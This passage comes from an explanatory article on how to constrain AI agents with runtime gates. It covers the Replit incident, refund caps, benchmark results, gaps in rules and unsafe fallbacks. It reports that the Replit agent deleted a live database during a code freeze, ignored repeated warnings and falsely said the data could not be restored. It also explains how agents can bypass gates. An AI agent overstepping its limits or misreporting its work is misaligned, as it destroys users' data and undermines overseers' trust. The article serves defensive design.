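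Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has an elaborate flight controller and a second one based on the 747's control laws, by then in use for over 25 years. The fallback can be much cruder. In Auto GCAS, which prevents aircraft from hitting the ground, the fallback is a preset roll-and-pull manoeuvre (*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, 2021). It can't complete a mission, but it only has to keep the aircraft safe.

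### The database that Replit's agent deleted

Many agents receive their rules only as text in the prompt, with no monitor to enforce them. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with an AI agent from the coding company Replit. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted the app's live database during a "code and action freeze", when it was supposed to change nothing. The database held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies. According to SaaStr, the agent kept making unauthorised changes after eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent also wrongly reported that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin recovered it.

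The eleven warnings could make a destructive command less likely, but they could not block one. Replit used a single database for both development and the live app, so the agent had direct access to customer data. No program checked the agent's commands before they ran.

Replit then separated the two databases. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can't modify the production database, which holds the live data, and can read it only through a read-only copy. Changes the agent makes to the structure of the development database still reach the live one when the user publishes an update. The publishing tool flags changes that could remove data and waits for approval, so protection against those changes depends on a person reading the warning.

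The company also improved its backups and announced a mode in which the agent can plan but not edit. SaaStr wrote afterwards that users still couldn't enforce a true code freeze. Telling the agent not to change the code was therefore still only an instruction, although the rule against touching live data was now enforced.

### What a gate needs

Taking away access works when the agent never needs it. A refund agent must pay refunds, so something has to judge each one. When an agent uses a tool, the language model writes the tool's name and inputs, and ordinary software carries out the call. A gate is a program that checks the call before it is carried out. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) defines a gate as a function that takes the proposed call and the current records and returns "allow" or "reject". If the gate rejects a call, the tool doesn't run, and either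 the agent receives the reason and can try something else or the system passes the case to a person.

The gate can guarantee that an agent follows a rule only if every action passes through the gate, the gate has enough information to check whether an action breaks the rule, and the system has something safe to do when the gate blocks an action.

Ways to bypass a gate are easy to overlook. AWS has sold a gate of this kind since March 2026, according to its announcement *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). It runs outside the agent's code and blocks everything the rules don't permit. But AWS describes it as enforcing rules on tool traffic routed through the gateway. An agent that also has a command line and a database password can change the database without going through the gate. The agent must also be unable to edit the rules or records the gate uses.

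A gate can enforce only some rules. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Shawn Ray, 2026) uses the example of an assistant that sends emails and payments. A gate can enforce a daily limit on payments to each recipient by keeping a running total. To enforce "send no personal information to unapproved recipients", the gate needs a classifier to recognise personal information. The classifier will make mistakes, so the earlier calculations for imperfect checks apply here too. No gate can enforce "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation", because it must decide whether to allow the payment before the confirmation comes. Ray proves that a gate can enforce a rule without interfering with permitted behaviour only if every violation happens at a definite step that the gate can recognise from the history so far.

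The gate's information also has to be true. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) makes this an explicit condition of its guarantee, along with checking each action before it takes effect. The guarantee therefore requires trusting the software that intercepts calls and gathers the facts, but not the language model.

### A refund agent with a daily cap

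Suppose a shop lets an agent issue refunds under three rules. The order must exist. The total refunded on an order may not exceed the price paid. The agent may not refund more than $2,000 in one day. The table shows five requests made on a day when the agent has already refunded $1,850.

| Request | Shop's records | What really happened | Gate's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80, order A | Paid $80, no refund yet | The parcel never arrived | Allow, total now $1,930 |
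| $80, order A | Paid $80, refunded $80 | The agent repeated itself | Reject |
| $45, order B | No such order | The model invented the number | Reject |
| $60, order C | Paid $60, no refund yet | The lamp works, but the customer says it's broken | Allow, total now $1,990 |
| $25, order D | Paid $25, no refund yet | The shop sent the wrong size | Pass to staff, since the total would be $2,015 |

The total starts each day at zero, and the gate allows a refund only if the new total is at most $2,000. The agent therefore can't pay out more than $2,000 in a day, even if the model makes mistakes, is deceived or was trained to cheat. The proof doesn't show that the refunds are deserved. The gate allowed a refund for a lamp that works and blocked one that the shop owed, because its records don't show the condition of a lamp.

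A $2,000 daily cap on refunds limits the severity of the agent's errors rather than their rate. If the agent normally makes 50 refunds of $30 a day and 4% are undeserved, the shop loses $60 a day, far less than the cap allows. The shop can measure this usual loss by sampling refunds, and it can rely on the cap even if the sample misses a fault. But if nobody reviews the refunds, a bad agent could cost the shop $730,000 in a year without breaking a rule. The cap is most useful when someone reviews refunds often enough to stop the agent after a few bad days.

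Whether a $2,000 daily limit holds depends on how the gate counts payments. If the counter resets at midnight, the agent can pay $2,000 just before and $2,000 just after, while a rolling 24-hour limit prevents this. Ten copies of the agent with separate counters could pay $20,000. If the gate updates the total only after each payment succeeds, two requests arriving together can both pass when there is room for only one. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) avoids this last problem by recording a call before the tool runs and keeping the record if the outcome is unknown.

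The limit also applies only to this tool. An agent that can issue gift cards needs a separate rule for them, and an agent that can edit an order's recorded price can raise its own limit on that order.

### Tasks completed with and without rules

Researchers have tested gates mainly on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers under a written company policy. Many of its airline tools carry out any well-formed request, even one the policy forbids. With GPT-4o mini as the agent, Reddy and colleagues found that 78% of failures left the airline's records wrong without an error message. They added four gates, including one that blocks cancellations the fare rules don't allow.

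*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) used a language model to turn the policy into fixed rules before the test, then enforced those rules without a language model. Sankar and colleagues wrote their rules in Lean and proved that the program's decisions always match the rules' formal meaning. The table shows the share of tasks that agents completed in each study.

| Rules by | Customer service domain | Model | Without rules | With rules |
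|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddy and colleagues | Airline | GPT-4o mini | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| | Airline | GPT-5.2 | 61.2% | 71.6% |
| Yu, Kim and Choi | Airline | Gemma 4 26B | 39.2% | 47.6% |
| | Airline | Llama 3.3 70B | 22.8% | 46.8% |
| | Retail | Gemma 4 26B | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Sankar and colleagues | Airline, retail, telecoms | Five Qwen models | 72.7% | 70.9% |

The two small falls and Gemma's gain on airline tasks could be due to chance. None of these models is among today's strongest, which probably attempt fewer forbidden actions. But GPT-5.2 still triggered a gate in 43 of 250 conversations.

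A forbidden change spoils the final records and fails the task, so rules that block it can raise the score by giving the agent another chance. The airline tasks seem to favour such rules, because the agent can pass many of them without changing anything. With the rules in place, Llama passed 117 of 250 conversations but made only 28 changes in total, so it changed nothing in at least 89 of the conversations it passed. An airline whose customers mostly ask for things they are entitled to would probably see a smaller gain.

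The rules stopped most violations. Yu, Kim and Choi judged the agents' changes with a separate, hand-written set of rules. With the gate, the share of Gemma's changes that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% on airline tasks and from 30.8% to 6.9% on retail tasks. If one "yes" from a customer may cover several announced changes, the shares fell from 36.8% to 2.6% and from 13.6% to 5.3%. In Sankar and colleagues' test, agents without the gate carried out at least 33 calls that the Lean rules forbid, and agents with it carried out none.

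The benchmark's score does not reflect all of this benefit, because a conversation can pass even if it includes a forbidden change. Without a gate, Gemma passed 239 retail conversations, 52 of which included a forbidden change. With the gate, it passed 229, 11 of which included one.

How much the rules reduce task completion depends on what they forbid. In another benchmark, Sankar and colleagues let agents read records but not change them, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. On the telecoms tasks, which rarely required changes, the share stayed at about 75%. Yu, Kim and Choi also cite results for CaMeL, a 2025 system from Google DeepMind that restricts what an agent may do with data from untrusted sources. Agents completed 77% of tasks with CaMeL in its main configuration, compared with 84% without CaMeL.

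A gate is redundant if the tools already enforce the policy. Reddy and colleagues found no benefit from a gate on eight retail tasks whose tools refused forbidden orders. A company that controls its refund software can put the price limit there, where it will also apply to human staff.

### Rules that miss cases

A fixed rule gives the same result every time, even when that result is wrong. Reddy and colleagues compared each blocked call with the correct solution to the task. All 161 blocks by their cancellation gate were correct, but only 2 of the 42 by their baggage gate were.

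Translating a policy into rules introduces other mistakes. In the work of Yu, Kim and Choi, an instruction to authenticate customers first became a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two tools that do the authenticating. Automatic checks caught this mistake. A telecoms policy told agents to make sure a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the resulting rule banned payment requests while a bill was overdue. When the researchers replayed old conversations through the rules, this rule refused 47 of 49 payment requests in conversations that had ended successfully. A builder can run this replay before switching a gate on, without making any new model calls.

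A missing rule is harder to notice because nothing gets blocked and nobody complains. The retail policy restricts where a refund may go and forbids exchanging an item for the same item, but the compiled rules include neither restriction. These two omissions account for 21 of the 40 forbidden changes that got past the retail gate.

Even a two-line policy can go wrong. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example in which one named employee may issue refunds of "$500 or less", but the code tests whether the amount is below 500, so it refuses a refund of exactly $500. The rule also limits each refund but not their total, so it would allow 100 refunds of $499, or $49,900 in all.

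### Harm made of permitted actions

Harm can build up in this way whenever a rule applies to each action or person separately. With a daily limit of $100 per recipient, like the one in Ray's example, an agent can still pay $100 each to 1,000 recipients, for a total of $100,000. A second limit on the total would prevent this, but only if someone thought to add it.

Other harms come from combinations of actions and can't be detected by adding up a total. An agent may have good reasons to read a confidential file and to email a supplier, but it shouldn't email the file's contents to the supplier. Palumbo and colleagues handle this by recording which messages and documents could have influenced each action. A rule can then block an outgoing email that depends on both confidential data and an untrusted document, while allowing one that depends only on public information. If the record is incomplete,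 the rule can miss a leak.

An agent can cause harm without calling a tool. For example, a medical agent can ignore a patient's allergy in its written advice, and Sankar and colleagues note that a gate on tool calls can't stop this. Bad advice also has no natural equivalent of a daily cap, because the harm depends on what the reader does with it.

### When stopping is not safe

Blocking an action is a safe fallback only if doing nothing is safe. Ray's theory assumes that a blocked call has no outside effect, and it leaves out delays and repeated attempts. But an agent might rebook a passenger by cancelling the old flight and then booking a new one. If the gate allows the cancellation and rejects the new booking, the passenger has no flight, even though both decisions may have followed the rules.

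The idea of a recoverable state suggests a better rule for this case. The gate should allow the cancellation only if a simple program could complete or undo the change afterwards, for example because the airline is already holding a seat on the new flight. The rule therefore has to cover the whole procedure instead of a single call.

Agents also don't always find a permitted way to continue. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) stresses that blocking unsafe actions doesn't ensure that the agent completes the task safely. In one airline task, the same gate repeatedly blocked Reddy and colleagues' agent, which failed all five attempts. When Sankar and colleagues told agents which rule they had broken, the agents met the missing requirement and carried out the action in 9.1% of cases, compared with 5.5% after a bare refusal. Many of the other actions were ones the policy never allows.

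A gate could instead offer a permitted alternative, which is closer to what a Simplex fallback does. Sankar and colleagues wrote a program that searches for a small change to a rejected call and proves that the rules allow the result. It succeeded for 88 of the 252 calls that the gate had rejected because of a wrong input. In 64 of those 88, it redirected a refund to the customer's original payment method. They have tested the program only on recorded conversations, so its effect on live agents is unknown.

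For refunds, a queue for human staff is a good enough fallback, because a customer can wait a day. An agent that adjusts a patient's ventilator can't wait for staff, because either a wrong setting or a stopped machine can kill the patient. Under Simplex, a language model could fill that role only if a verified controller could take over at any moment.
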